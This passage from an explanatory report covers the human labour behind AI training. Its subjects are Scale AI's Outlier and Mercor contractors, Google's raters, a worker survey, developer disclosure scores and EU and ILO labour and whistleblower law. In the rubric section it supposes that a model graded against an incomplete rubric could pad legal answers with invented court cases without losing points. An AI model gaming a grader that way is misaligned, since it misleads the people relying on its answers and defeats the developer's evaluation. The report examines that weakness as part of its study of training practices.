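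Much will depend on whether the workers' consent was valid. The GDPR requires people to give consent freely, and European regulators doubt that employees usually can, because they fear the consequences of refusing. A person who can't earn anything on Outlier without a face scan is in much the same position, even if Scale can reply that its workers are contractors who may go elsewhere. Outlier's *Privacy Policy* states that the platform may share personal information with affiliates, business partners and service providers. The regulators will have to decide whether such disclosures told workers enough for their consent to count.

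The Facebook tracker matters more because Meta has a stake in Scale AI. Lisa Steinfeld Leiser, a lawyer at noyb, asked why LinkedIn or Facebook should know which tasks people are working on. If the tracker sent Meta a project's name along with the worker's contact details, Meta could learn something about who was working for its competitors. This is an inference from the allegation. The same concern would apply to Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn and also develops AI models.

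Because Scale has no main establishment in the EU, no single regulator leads the case, and the four authorities could reach different conclusions. Each can fine Scale up to 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher, but might struggle to collect the money from a company in San Francisco. An order to stop the tracking could have more effect if Scale wants to keep recruiting European workers. noyb has also asked the regulators to examine how Outlier assigns tasks, which affects workers' pay as well as their privacy. Le Bonniec cites a precedent in Italy, where the data protection authority fined the delivery company Glovo in 2021 over similar game-like incentives.

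## Mercor, Google's raters and the hiring of professionals

Outlier's search for people with degrees is part of a wider change in what developers buy. Labelling used to consist mostly of simple judgements that almost anyone could learn to make, and developers often bought it where wages were low. They still do, but they now also spend billions of dollars on work by doctors, lawyers, programmers and writers, many of them in the United States. Axios' *New gig alert* (2025) reports that OpenAI was working with students from the Juilliard School to teach a model to compose, and with former investment bankers to teach models the work of junior staff. Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes reporters who judge whether a model's text is clear and accurate.

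Some recruits took this work after losing their old jobs to AI. One drafted episodes of a television show until the producers started using ChatGPT.

### Why a legal memo needs a rubric

When a model writes code, a computer can often run it and check the result within seconds. The model can try a problem thousands of times, and training reinforces the attempts that work. Models therefore became reliable at programming sooner than at most other office work. A legal memo has no such check. Two good lawyers may disagree about it, and a fluent memo that cites the wrong statute may impress a non-lawyer more than a clumsy memo that cites the right one.

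Developers pay professionals to write tests for their models. A lawyer, for example, invents a realistic request, writes a sample answer and writes a rubric listing what a good answer should contain. The developer's model then attempts the request many times. A grader, often another model, scores each attempt against the rubric, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The developer can also keep some rubrics out of training and use them to test the finished model.

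Developers learn most from requests their model gets wrong, so some projects accept only requests that make the model fail, called "stumpers". These become harder to write as models improve. One worker with a master's degree in linguistics used to submit three or four rubrics a week, but by late 2025 he struggled to submit even one, and his project soon ended.

Longer tasks need more material, so Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits professionals for AI developers, has had teams of consultants or bankers play the staff of an imaginary company. They produced a hundred or more documents about a single project, such as a mining firm's plan to enter the data-centre business. Other workers then set tasks for a model with access to those files.

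### A rubric worth ten points

In this invented example, a tenant finds that her landlord has changed the locks, and she asks a chatbot what she can do that night. A lawyer writes the rubric for grading the chatbot's answer.

| What the answer does | Points |
|---|---|
| Explains that the landlord needs a court order to evict her | 4 |
| Says how to get emergency help that evening | 3 |
| Cites the right statute | 2 |
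| Recommends seeing a lawyer | 1 |
| Suggests getting back in without the landlord's permission | −5 |

Answer A explains the rule, cites the statute, gives the number of the court's emergency line and tells the tenant she could call a locksmith. It earns nine points and loses five, so it scores four. Answer B explains the rule and recommends seeing a lawyer, which earns five points but gives the tenant nothing she can use that night. Training would therefore push the model towards B. If the lawyer who set the penalty had made it three points, A would have won 6 to 5.

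The size of the penalty is a judgement about safety. A landlords' lawyer might think the sentence about the locksmith could provoke a fight, while a tenants' lawyer might consider it the most useful sentence in the answer. The rubric also has no penalty for inventing a court case, so a model could pad its answers with fake cases without losing points.

The developer's instructions usually set the subject and format, and reviewers can send the lawyer's rubric back. But instructions can't cover every case like the locksmith's, so a contractor decides some of what counts as safe. The executives who approved the developer's safety framework will probably never see decisions such as the minus five.

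### How Mercor works

Brendan Foody, Adarsh Hiremath and Surya Midha founded Mercor in 2023, when all three were 19. It began by matching overseas engineers with technology companies, then switched to training data because AI developers kept asking it for professionals. Investors valued it at $10 billion in 2025, and by early 2026 it said about 30,000 people were working on its platform each week.

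In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) puts Mercor's network at more than five million experts. If 30,000 of them worked in a given week, that would be about one in 170. Mercor has grown since it gave the weekly figure, but even three times as many workers would be fewer than one in 50. A large network costs the company little, because an AI conducts the job interviews and contractors earn nothing while they wait for work.

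Workers often don't know whose model they are training. Managers call the developer "the client", and one Mercor agreement allows workers to say only that they provide expertise in a given field to a top AI lab. Confidentiality protects the developer's plans but weakens the worker's bargaining position, since a lawyer who has written 200 good rubrics can't show them to another firm or use them to argue for a higher rate.

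Projects can end within days of starting. A developer typically orders a batch of data, pauses to check whether it improved the model, and then orders more, changes the instructions or goes to another supplier. If the new instructions make each task slower, Mercor's price to the developer no longer covers the cost, and Mercor has to cut pay, shorten the time allowed or accept a smaller margin. Workers complain mostly about the pay cuts and shorter time limits. Mercor replied that project work can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who had expected a full-time job.

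In November 2025 Mercor ended a project on which about 5,000 people were tagging Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour. It then invited them to a new project at $16 an hour, which workers said was the same job. Futurism also reports the workers' complaint. The new rate was below California's minimum wage, but minimum wage laws generally don't cover independent contractors. A supervisor wrote that Mercor wouldn't actively recruit in states where the minimum wage was above the new rate, though people there who were already on the project could continue.

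Advertised rates for scarce skills are much higher. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering that amount to civil rights attorneys, and Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reports a still higher top rate. But income also depends on how steady the work is. Bianet, a Turkish news site, interviewed a communications expert whose client cut the time allowed for each task and tripled the number of workers. Her paid hours fell from 20 a week to a total of three over her final two weeks. Even at $400 an hour, three hours' work would pay $1,200, less than a full-time worker on $16 an hour would earn in two weeks.

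Some workers do well, including a playwright who made $10,000 a month. But a screenwriter told Josh Dzieza of The Verge that the work was "the gig economy to the very extreme" (quoted in Longreads' summary of his feature). Mercor's tracking software records what workers do on their computers and can deduct time it classes as unproductive. One man turned the tracker off while he read the instructions so that he would appear faster, which meant he wasn't paid for reading them.

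By April 2026, workers had filed three class actions, arguing that Mercor controls them so much that it should treat them as employees.

### The breach of March 2026

In March 2026 hackers broke into Mercor through LiteLLM, a free software library that lets programs use many AI models. They had planted malicious code in a version of the library, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Mercor told its staff on 31 March that the incident had also affected thousands of other organisations.

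Workers had filed at least seven class actions within weeks, according to Bindley's *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026) lists the material exposed, according to the suits: recordings of job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers. Some plaintiffs also fear that the hackers took Social Security numbers and addresses. One suit covers more than 40,000 people, and Hausfeld, a law firm that represents plaintiffs, puts the stolen data at several terabytes in *Mercor Data Breach*, citing public reports and court filings.

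People can't replace their faces the way they can replace a stolen password. Mercor collected much of this material to check applicants and monitor workers' hours, so the theft may have exposed the workers it monitored most closely to the most harm.

Besides suing over the breach, plaintiffs allege that Mercor shared data from monitored computers with clients, trained AI models on interview recordings, and trained clients' models on material that may belong to other companies. Mercor said in April that it "strongly" disputes these "speculative claims", complies with the law and acted quickly to contain the breach. No court had ruled on the claims at that time.

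Meta paused its work with Mercor after the data breach and began its own investigation. WIRED's *Meta pauses work with Mercor after data breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also investigated whether the breach had exposed its training data, but kept its projects running. Contractors on Meta's projects could no longer log hours. They may have had their personal data exposed and lost their income in the same week, although they had no part in choosing Mercor's software. The pause was still in force on 23 April.

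The breach did little visible damage to Mercor's growth. Weinberg and Hornstein, in *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, report gross revenue of $614 million for the first half of 2026, 70 per cent more than in all of 2025. In November investors put $750 million into the company at a valuation of $20 billion, double its valuation a year earlier. Foody's announcement of the investment mentions neither the breach nor the lawsuits.

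### One supplier for several rivals

Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Makers of AI models supplied about 91 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, or roughly $560 million. These companies keep their methods secret from one another but send descriptions of their models' weaknesses to the same supplier.

A supplier shared by three developers may hold parts of all three companies' training plans, so a thief could steal those parts by breaking into the supplier instead of three well-defended companies. The supplier also depends on software it didn't write, such as LiteLLM. The developers' own security can't make up for a weakness in the supplier or its software. Google could leave Scale AI when Meta bought into it, but switching suppliers doesn't help much if the new one also works for Google's competitors.

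Sharing a supplier can also spread mistakes. If Mercor never told the lawyers writing its rubrics to penalise invented court cases, models from several developers could all learn to cite them. An evaluator comparing those models might find no difference between them and conclude that the problem was hard. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would have trouble detecting it because neither Mercor nor the developers publish the rubrics used in training.

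Mercor uses the same experts and evaluation methods for AI laboratories and ordinary companies. Foody presents this overlap as an advantage, saying that "what we learn on one side makes us better on the other", but a customer might reasonably ask what exactly Mercor carries from one side to the other. Mercor also publishes the APEX leaderboards, which rank models on professional work. This gives it much the same conflict of interest that Scale had before Meta bought its stake.

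Developers could reduce the risk by splitting a project among suppliers, or by having contractors work only on the developer's own computers. Both would cost more, and a worker would still have to read a request to write a rubric for it.

### Google's raters at GlobalLogic

Google contracts out much of its human rating work to GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi. The Nation (2025) reports that GlobalLogic employed about 1,400 raters under a Google contract. They grade and rewrite AI answers and draft instructions for training Google's products. Some have backgrounds in education or hold doctorates.

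Raters doing similar work can have quite different employment terms. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Alphabet Workers Union (part of the Communications Workers of America) and the nonprofit TechEquity, says GlobalLogic hires some raters directly and others through at least seven staffing firms. The Nation found that raters from staffing firms earned about two thirds of what their colleagues did after the firms took their share. The report says many of them also get no paid holidays, and some get no sick pay.

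GlobalLogic laid off hundreds of people in early 2025. That September, journalists reported that it had dismissed more than 200 others who worked on Google's AI, after raters had complained about pay and conditions. Some of the workers called the dismissals retaliation, and two filed complaints with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects workers' right to organise.

Google replied that the raters worked for GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, and that those companies were responsible for their employment and working conditions. It also said it audits suppliers against a code of conduct. GlobalLogic declined to comment. The timing alone doesn't prove retaliation, because GlobalLogic had been cutting jobs for months before the dispute became public. Comparing the raters it dismissed with those it kept would give better evidence, by showing whether raters who had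 complained were more likely to be dismissed.

Meta has made a similar argument about its former moderators in Kenya. In both cases the client shapes the work without being the formal employer. An employee of one GlobalLogic subcontractor recalled a meeting where the man in charge of all rating projects for Google told raters they would lose their jobs if they didn't get their times down. In late 2024 Google also changed a rule that had encouraged raters to skip specialised answers they weren't qualified to judge, and told them to rate the parts they understood. A rater with no medical training could therefore approve an answer's clear writing even if it recommended the wrong drug.

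American raters have had more success in bargaining than Kenyan labellers. In 2023 people who rate Google's search results won a rise from as little as $10 an hour to $14. A year later, Google Help contractors at the consulting firm Accenture negotiated a contract that includes 30 days' notice of layoffs, six weeks' severance pay and a ban on software that records keystrokes. Sama's staff in Nairobi lacked similar protections when Meta left.

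### The survey of American data workers

The union and TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. They tested the questionnaire on union members, then posted it on social media and shared it through workers' networks. Respondents worked for 28 companies, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and Welocalize. The Alphabet Workers Union (2025) announced the results on 30 September, two weeks after news of the dismissals at GlobalLogic.

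| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Median hourly wage | $15 |
| Median paid hours a week | 29 |
| Spend at least three hours a week waiting for tasks | 66% |
| Get paid for waiting | 30% |
| Have health insurance through the employer | 23% |
| Rely on public assistance | 25% |
| Have no mental health support from the employer | 62% |
| Have had a suspension | 31% |
| Believe they are training AI to replace their own jobs | 36% |

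A worker with 29 paid hours a week at $15 an hour earns $22,620 a year if they work all 52 weeks. More than half of the respondents had another job. Of those who had been suspended, 88 per cent received no pay during the suspension.

Some of the report's findings are weaker than they look. It says 87 per cent of respondents are "regularly" assigned tasks they aren't trained for, but that includes people who said it happened about once a month. Only 46 per cent said it happened several times a week or more. Only 22 respondents had worked out their real hourly pay, including waiting time, so the 73 per cent of them who thought it had fallen below the minimum wage at some point amount to about 16 people. The report also gives the share of independent contractors as 23 per cent in one place and 19 per cent in another.

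The 160 people were not a random sample. For a random sample of that size, percentages for the whole group would have a margin of error of about 8 points, but that margin doesn't account for bias in who responded, and recruiting more people the same way wouldn't remove the bias. People who follow a union online or belong to a workers' network probably have more grievances than average, and a lawyer on $400 an hour has less reason to fill in the form. The wage figure also leaves out two respondents who reported much higher pay. There may be some bias in the other direction, because people who fear breaking a confidentiality agreement may have stayed away.

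The survey is good evidence that unpaid waiting and unpaid suspensions occur at several companies in the United States. It can't establish that a quarter of American data workers rely on public assistance. It also doesn't establish the report's broader claim that conditions in the United States are similar to those in poorer countries, because it covered only workers in the United States. A wage of $15 before tax is about eleven times the lowest take-home pay of Sama's labellers on the OpenAI project, although living costs in the United States are far higher too. The way companies organise the work is more similar than the pay, with unpaid waiting, vague targets and several firms between the worker and the client.

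### Replacement or addition

Professional work seems mostly to have supplemented cheap labelling rather than replaced it. Sama's labelling for Meta, the Chinese buyers' WhatsApp groups in Kenya and Remotasks in Cameroon were all still active in 2025 or later. SOMO found that 20 of the 30 data-work companies it studied are headquartered in the United States, but that much of the labour takes place in the Global South.

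The cheaper work could shrink as a share of spending and still grow in volume. For example, a developer might spend $10 million on labelling at $2 an hour, which buys five million hours. Two years later it might spend $12 million at the same rate, plus $60 million on professionals at $60 an hour. The cheaper work would fall from all of the budget to 17 per cent, but it would grow to six million hours, compared with one million for the professionals.

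Some places have clearly lost work. Kenya did when Scale closed Remotasks there, but Scale gave security as the reason, so the closure is weak evidence that professionals took the jobs. To settle the question, researchers would need to know how many hours of work developers buy in each country each year, and developers don't publish those figures.

The line between simple and professional work doesn't follow national borders either. Many of the people who did Mercor's simple $16 video tagging were Americans. The Russian company Yandex pays its specialists much less than Mercor does, according to Bianet, though it has a reputation for steadier work. One of its consultants had been on the same project for two years when his team of 30 learned by email that it was over.

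### What AI graders have taken over

Rubrics made it much easier to use models as graders. A model asked to judge a memo's quality may favour length, but it can usually tell whether the memo mentions a court order. Models have therefore taken over much of the repetitive scoring that people used to do answer by answer. People still write the rubrics and check the graders. Those checks matter because judge models can be too lenient, as the government institutes found in their joint tests.

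Raters can see that some of their work helps to automate rating itself. One who worked on Google projects in Texas said the tasks included rating AI-generated ratings of AI tasks. If an AI grader learns from such judgements to agree with people 95 per cent of the time, a developer can reserve human raters for the cases where its confidence is low. Raters would then get fewer hours, and their work would be harder because the AI grader would handle the easy answers.

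Some supposedly human judgement already comes from a model. Andrew Lauzon, a GlobalLogic rater and union member, said raters were told to ask Google's Gemini when they didn't know something, because independent research took too long. Mercor forbids the practice, but a retail expert there used chatbots to help with stumpers after managers cut the time for each task from eight hours to three and a half. A developer that pays for expert judgement but gets a chatbot's may train its next model on the last one's errors. The cheapest precaution is probably to give experts enough time to do the work themselves.

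## What companies disclose about outsourced work and what the law requires

Most of what the public knows about data labellers comes from reporters, lawsuits and the workers themselves. The long reports that developers publish with new models rarely mention this work. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examines the reports released with 186 models. Only 15 of them, or 8.06 per cent, mentioned the people who label data or moderate content.

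Labour was one of seven topics in the study, alongside bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy and financial costs. The team also examined 248 later sources, mostly outsiders' studies and leaderboards, and interviewed ten people who build, test or govern models.

### What the scores measure

Each report received a score from 0 to 3 on each topic, depending on how much detail it gave. For labour, a developer's report might earn these scores (the wording and the wage are invented):

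| Score | What the report contains |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing about labellers |
| 1 | "We care about the wellbeing of the people who label our data" |
| 2 | Labellers earned at least $9 an hour |
| 3 | The same wage, with the countries, the number of workers, whether waiting time counts and how the developer checked |

The scale measures detail, not decent treatment. A developer that fully documented a wage of $1 an hour would score 3.

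The 15 reports that mentioned labour scored about 23 points in total, judging by the averages in the appendix, so at least seven of them mentioned it only vaguely. Google and the Canadian developer Cohere had the highest labour scores among the large companies, at 0.67 each. Anthropic and Meta scored zero on labour for every model in the sample. All 33 models released between April and September 2025, the last six months in the study, also scored zero on labour.

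Across all seven topics, developers scored an average of 0.77 and third parties 2.64. The scoring method favours third parties, because a developer's report gets 0 on every topic it leaves out, while an outside study is scored only on the topics it examined. The gap therefore reflects both the topics developers skip and the lower level of detail they give on the ones they cover.

The paper also gives 0.77 as the average for academic developers, but the match with the overall average is a coincidence. The academic figure covers only reports published when a model came out, which average about 0.56 across all developers. The overall figure also includes results that developers published later, which are far fewer but more detailed, averaging roughly 2.

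One interviewee at a company said evaluations often go ahead only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics, "or if regulation forces us".

### Why outsiders can't fill the gap

Reuel and colleagues found no third-party evaluations of labour. An outside researcher can measure a model's bias by asking it questions, but cannot find out what its labellers earned this way, because a model trained by people paid $2 an hour may give the same answers as one trained by people paid $200 an hour. To evaluate labour, a researcher would need to know how many labellers worked on the model, in which countries and on which tasks, and only the developer and its suppliers have that information.

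The search was limited to evaluations of particular models, so it probably missed studies of labelling such as Fairwork's scores for employers. Reporters have also obtained payslips from Sama's work for OpenAI. But such sources cover one supplier or contract at a time and don't show what share of a model's labels came from it.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, scores developers on what they disclose. Three items in the December 2025 edition concern people who write or label data: whether a developer names its five largest sources of such data, publishes the instructions it gave them, and describes the workers' pay, locations and protections. The center's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which covers the models o3 and o4-mini, gives OpenAI 0 on all three. OpenAI disclosed that "human trainers" had supplied some of its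 data, but not who hired them or where.

A developer could get a full score on the item about workers while disclosing little about them. It has to name only countries with at least 25 per cent of the workers, so if it spread the work evenly over five countries, it could name none of them. It also gets the point if it admits that it doesn't know the workers' conditions, which would tell readers something but earn the same credit as a detailed account of good conditions.

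### The terms in SOMO's review

SOMO tried to find out who supplies data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, and on what terms. It found 30 suppliers through news reports, union statements and company publications. It did not compare the suppliers' contracts clause by clause, and most of those contracts aren't public. Silva reports that in 2025 Amazon, Google and Meta refused to disclose which annotation services they used.

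The review describes some terms that limit what workers can do about a grievance. Crowdwork platforms pay by the task, and only if the client approves the result. In 2024 Intercept Brasil reported that one platform used by Google required workers to give up their right to collective legal action. Amazon's cloud marketplace, which recommends labelling firms to other companies, checks whether a firm's employees sign non-disclosure agreements, but SOMO found no sign that it checks how the firm treats them.

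Contract terms that let clients keep rejected work without paying for it, bar joint claims and impose secrecy would do more harm together than separately. Suppose a client rejects 40 of a worker's tasks at $1.50 each but keeps the labels. The worker loses $60, which is probably too little for a lawyer to take the case. If this happened to 5,000 workers, their joint claim would be worth $300,000, but a waiver would force each of them to sue alone, and a strict secrecy agreement could stop them from comparing notes. SOMO's evidence shows that such terms exist, but it doesn't show how common they are or whether any one platform uses them all.

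Fairwork had assessed only four of the 30 suppliers, and each scored less than 5 out of 10. Two of the four guaranteed the minimum wage, and one protected workers' freedom to organise. Appen, one of the 30, told SOMO that it has since introduced pay rates at or above the local minimum wage.

Whether a supplier can keep its promises also depends on its clients. Google provided about 30 per cent of Appen's revenue when it ended their contract in 2024. American workers on the project had won a pay rise the year before. Google said it wanted to be more efficient. Whatever the reason, a law that binds only the supplier leaves the client free to take the work elsewhere.

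### The EU's Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, requires member states to presume that people who work through a digital platform are its employees if the platform directs and controls their work. The platform can try to prove otherwise. According to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), the directive also bans dismissal by algorithm, requires platforms to explain how their automated systems monitor people, and bars platforms from reading workers' private conversations or predicting who will join a union.

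*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) also describes a right under which platforms must give workers a private channel for contacting one another. This would be especially useful to labellers, because people who rank chatbot answers at home may never learn a colleague's name, while couriers can meet outside a restaurant.

Outlier would be a strong candidate for the presumption because it sets time limits, allocates tasks and can close accounts. It would also have to explain any automated monitoring, including the kind noyb alleges in its complaints.

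Most workers can't use these rights yet. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). As of late November, eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft. Until a country passes its law, workers there generally can't enforce the directive against a private company.

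Governments can be fined for adopting a directive late, as Germany was in 2025, when the EU's Court of Justice ordered it to pay €34 million over a different directive, on whistleblowers. Fines don't guarantee good laws, however, and *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) reports unions' warnings that some countries plan to weaken their existing labour laws.

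The directive covers platform work performed in the EU (EU-OSHA, 2024). It therefore protects a person in Milan who works for Outlier, even though Outlier's owner is in San Francisco. It doesn't protect Boris, the student in Cameroon who labels street scenes for Remotasks, and wouldn't even if a French company bought his labels.

The directive also places no duties on a developer that simply buys finished labels, because the developer is neither a platform nor an intermediary. The presumption of employment applies between the worker and the platform. If an intermediary stands between them, the worker must get equivalent protection, and Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026) notes that countries may make the platform and the intermediary jointly liable. Poland's draft would extend the presumption to the intermediary.

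### The ILO's Convention No. 193

The International Labour Organization (ILO) is a United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions negotiate labour treaties. On 12 June 2026 it adopted Convention No. 193, on decent work in the platform economy, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions. The treaty covers employees and the self-employed. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) lists data labelling and content moderation among the types of work covered.

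The ILO had planned to supplement the convention with a second, non-binding text containing detailed guidance. National Law Review says the convention has this supplement, but Human Rights Watch, which contributed to the drafting, reports that negotiators ran out of time to finish it.

The final text of the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) requires governments to give platform workers several rights that labellers have lacked. A worker can ask for a written explanation if an automated system makes a decision that seriously harms her access to work. If the system withholds her pay or closes her account, she can ask for a review with "appropriate human involvement". The right to a review could have helped Joan Kinyua, who got only automated replies when a platform suspended her.

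Workers may leave a situation that they reasonably believe puts their life or health in imminent and serious danger. De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, argues that this right covers an online worker exposed to harmful content without protection. A platform might reply that psychological harm isn't imminent because it builds up slowly, and national courts would have to decide.

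The rules on pay are weaker. Employees must receive at least the minimum wage, but most platforms classify their labellers as self-employed, and governments need only consider whether to extend the minimum wage to self-employed workers.

Unlike the EU directive, the convention could protect a labeller in Nairobi, because a country that ratifies it must apply it to everyone who does platform work on its territory. Platforms often choose another country's law in their terms, but under the convention the law of the place where the work is done should "preferably" apply, taking the contract into account. De Stefano, who advised the workers' side in the negotiations, thinks a platform still couldn't rely on a clause that sends a worker to a distant court over a small sum, because another article provides for easy access to remedies. A platform's lawyer would put more weight on "preferably".

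The treaty would probably not cover some labellers even in a country that ratified it. The convention defines a platform as using automated decision-making, so a middleman who runs a WhatsApp group by hand may not count as one. Sama's office staff may not be covered either if managers rather than software organise their work. A government can also exclude "limited categories" of workers or platforms where it faces special problems of a substantial nature. A country worried about losing labelling jobs might try to use this exception.

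The convention binds only countries that ratify it, and it comes into force twelve months after the second ratification, so it can't bind anyone before June 2027. The US government voted against it, and Littler's *ILO Adopts Convention Governing Platform Workers* calls American ratification unlikely. American platforms that recruit workers in ratifying countries would still have to obey the resulting laws. Those laws would have to divide responsibility between platforms and intermediaries, but no article of the convention gives the client a duty of its own.

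### Due diligence after the cuts

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive will require large companies to look for serious harm to people in their supply chains, including abuses of labour rights, and to take reasonable steps to prevent or end it. This applies whether the workers are inside or outside the EU.

The original 2024 version of the directive applied to EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in annual turnover. After a campaign to reduce costs for business, lawmakers agreed in December 2025 to raise these thresholds to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion. The directive covers a non-EU company if its turnover inside the EU exceeds €1.5 billion. Lawmakers also postponed the start to July 2029 and removed the EU-wide rules that would have let victims claim compensation, so a labeller's right to sue will depend on national law. Regulators will be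 able to fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are still far above the threshold, and Silva expects the directive to apply to the big technology companies despite the cuts. Smaller developers, such as Mistral, probably fall below the threshold.

A developer covered by the directive would have to ask, for example, whether people who read descriptions of child abuse for its safety filter get counselling, and use its influence if they don't. It would be hard for a company to argue that it can't investigate such questions, because Microsoft has already assessed the human rights risks in its AI supply chain and identified low wages, unpaid labour and unsafe conditions. But the directive requires reasonable effort rather than a particular result, so a company could comply while some of its labellers remained badly paid.

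| Law | Status in December 2026 | Labeller in Italy | Labeller in Kenya | Developer that buys the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform Work Directive | National laws due; four countries on time | Protected if working through a platform | Not protected | No duty unless it runs the platform |
| ILO Convention No. 193 | Adopted, not in force | Protected if Italy ratifies | Protected if Kenya ratifies | No duty unless it runs the platform |
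| Due diligence directive | Applies from July 2029 | Within the buyer's duty | Within the buyer's duty | Must act if it is large enough |

### Employers' objections

Employers resisted an ILO treaty for years. An expert meeting in 2022 ended without conclusions after a late-night walkout, according to OnLabor. In later negotiations, employers' representatives asked for more flexible and less prescriptive rules. They got some of what they wanted, and Nation Thailand reports that an employers' organisation welcomed each country's freedom to decide who is an employee under its own law.

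Gig workers in the United States and a dozen other countries told Human Rights Watch that they spent 30 to 50 per cent of their working hours waiting for orders without pay. If a platform had to pay a labeller for waiting time that made up 40 per cent of her hours, each hour of labelling would cost it two thirds more. It would probably accept fewer people and put them on shifts, and a parent who labels for an hour after the children are asleep might then lose the work. Scale makes a similar point when it stresses that Remotasks workers choose their own hours.

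That would be a real loss, particularly where other jobs are scarce. But the objection applies more to making every labeller an employee, which these laws don't do. The EU's presumption applies only where a platform directs and controls the work, and the convention leaves self-employed people without a guaranteed minimum wage. The freedom to choose one's hours is also worth less if tasks appear unpredictably and go to whoever clicks first.

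Cost is a stronger objection to rules that apply in only one place, because a platform that finds Italian labellers too expensive can recruit in a country with weaker laws. Due diligence avoids this problem because the duty stays with the buyer, but the easiest way for a developer to reduce its legal risk may be to drop a supplier that attracts bad publicity. The supplier's workers then lose their jobs, as more than 1,000 did after Meta ended its labelling contract with Sama in 2026. The directive treats suspending a supplier as a last resort, but a client does not have to renew a contract that has expired.

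### Protection for whistleblowers

People who discover a problem also need to be able to report it, even though most evaluators and labellers sign secrecy agreements. California and the EU protect quite different groups of people who report problems.

SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning a frontier developer's employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken SB 53. The developer may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to stop them. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. An earlier version of the bill also covered contractors and unpaid advisers, but the legislature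 removed those protections.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive covers almost anyone who learns of a breach of certain EU laws through work, including self-employed people and the staff of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. Those laws have included the AI Act since August 2026. A secrecy agreement doesn't bind someone who reasonably believes that revealing the information is necessary to report the breach.

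| Person | SB 53 | EU whistleblower law |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's safety researcher | Protected | Protected |
| Developer's other employees | Not protected, though California's general whistleblower law may help | Protected |
| Freelance red teamer | Not protected | Protected |
| Embedded assessor's staff | Not protected | Protected |
| Labeller at a supplier outside the EU | Not protected | Uncertain and hard to enforce |

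SB 53 and the AI Act offer little help to a labeller who wants to report unpaid wages. SB 53 covers catastrophic risk and the developer's own safety duties, and the AI Act doesn't regulate labellers' pay.

### A misreported test

In this invented case, a large Californian developer hires a testing firm, which hires Marta, a freelance chemist in Lisbon. She grades 500 answers about toxic gases from an unreleased model and marks 20 (4 per cent) as dangerous. The developer's safety framework rules out release if the rate is above 2 per cent. The developer releases the model anyway, in Europe and America, and publishes a summary that mentions eight dangerous answers (1.6 per cent). Marta still has her grading sheet, but her contract forbids her to discuss the work.

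There could be an innocent explanation. For example, other chemists may have regraded the missing 12 answers, and the summary may have left this out. Marta can't find out by herself, which is a good reason for someone with the power to demand documents to look into it.

SB 53 bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. Marta can send her sheet to California's attorney general, who can seek a penalty. SB 53 would protect a safety researcher at the developer who sent the same sheet, but it won't protect Marta if the testing firm drops her or the developer threatens to sue, because she isn't the developer's employee.

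EU law protects her much better. She can report to the testing firm, the developer or the Commission's AI Office, and she needs only reasonable grounds to believe, at the time, that the summary was false. If the testing firm then ends her contract, she can sue in a Portuguese court, where the firm would have to show that it had another reason. She should leave the dangerous answers out of any report that doesn't need them, since the law protects only the disclosures necessary to reveal the breach.

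If Marta posted the sheet online that evening instead, she would probably lose this protection. Before going public, people are normally expected to report the problem to an authority and wait, usually up to three months, for it to act. The exceptions include an imminent danger to the public and a real risk that the authority would ignore the report or that evidence would disappear.

If the testing firm had hired a chemist in Nairobi instead, she could still send her sheet to the AI Office, and the Commission could still investigate because the model is on sale in Europe. But the directive doesn't clearly extend to people who work outside the EU, and a European court would have trouble making a Kenyan firm give her job back. The developer could remove much of this difference without a new law by writing into its contracts, and requiring its suppliers to write into theirs, that anyone who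 works on a safety test may take concerns to a regulator without losing work or being sued.
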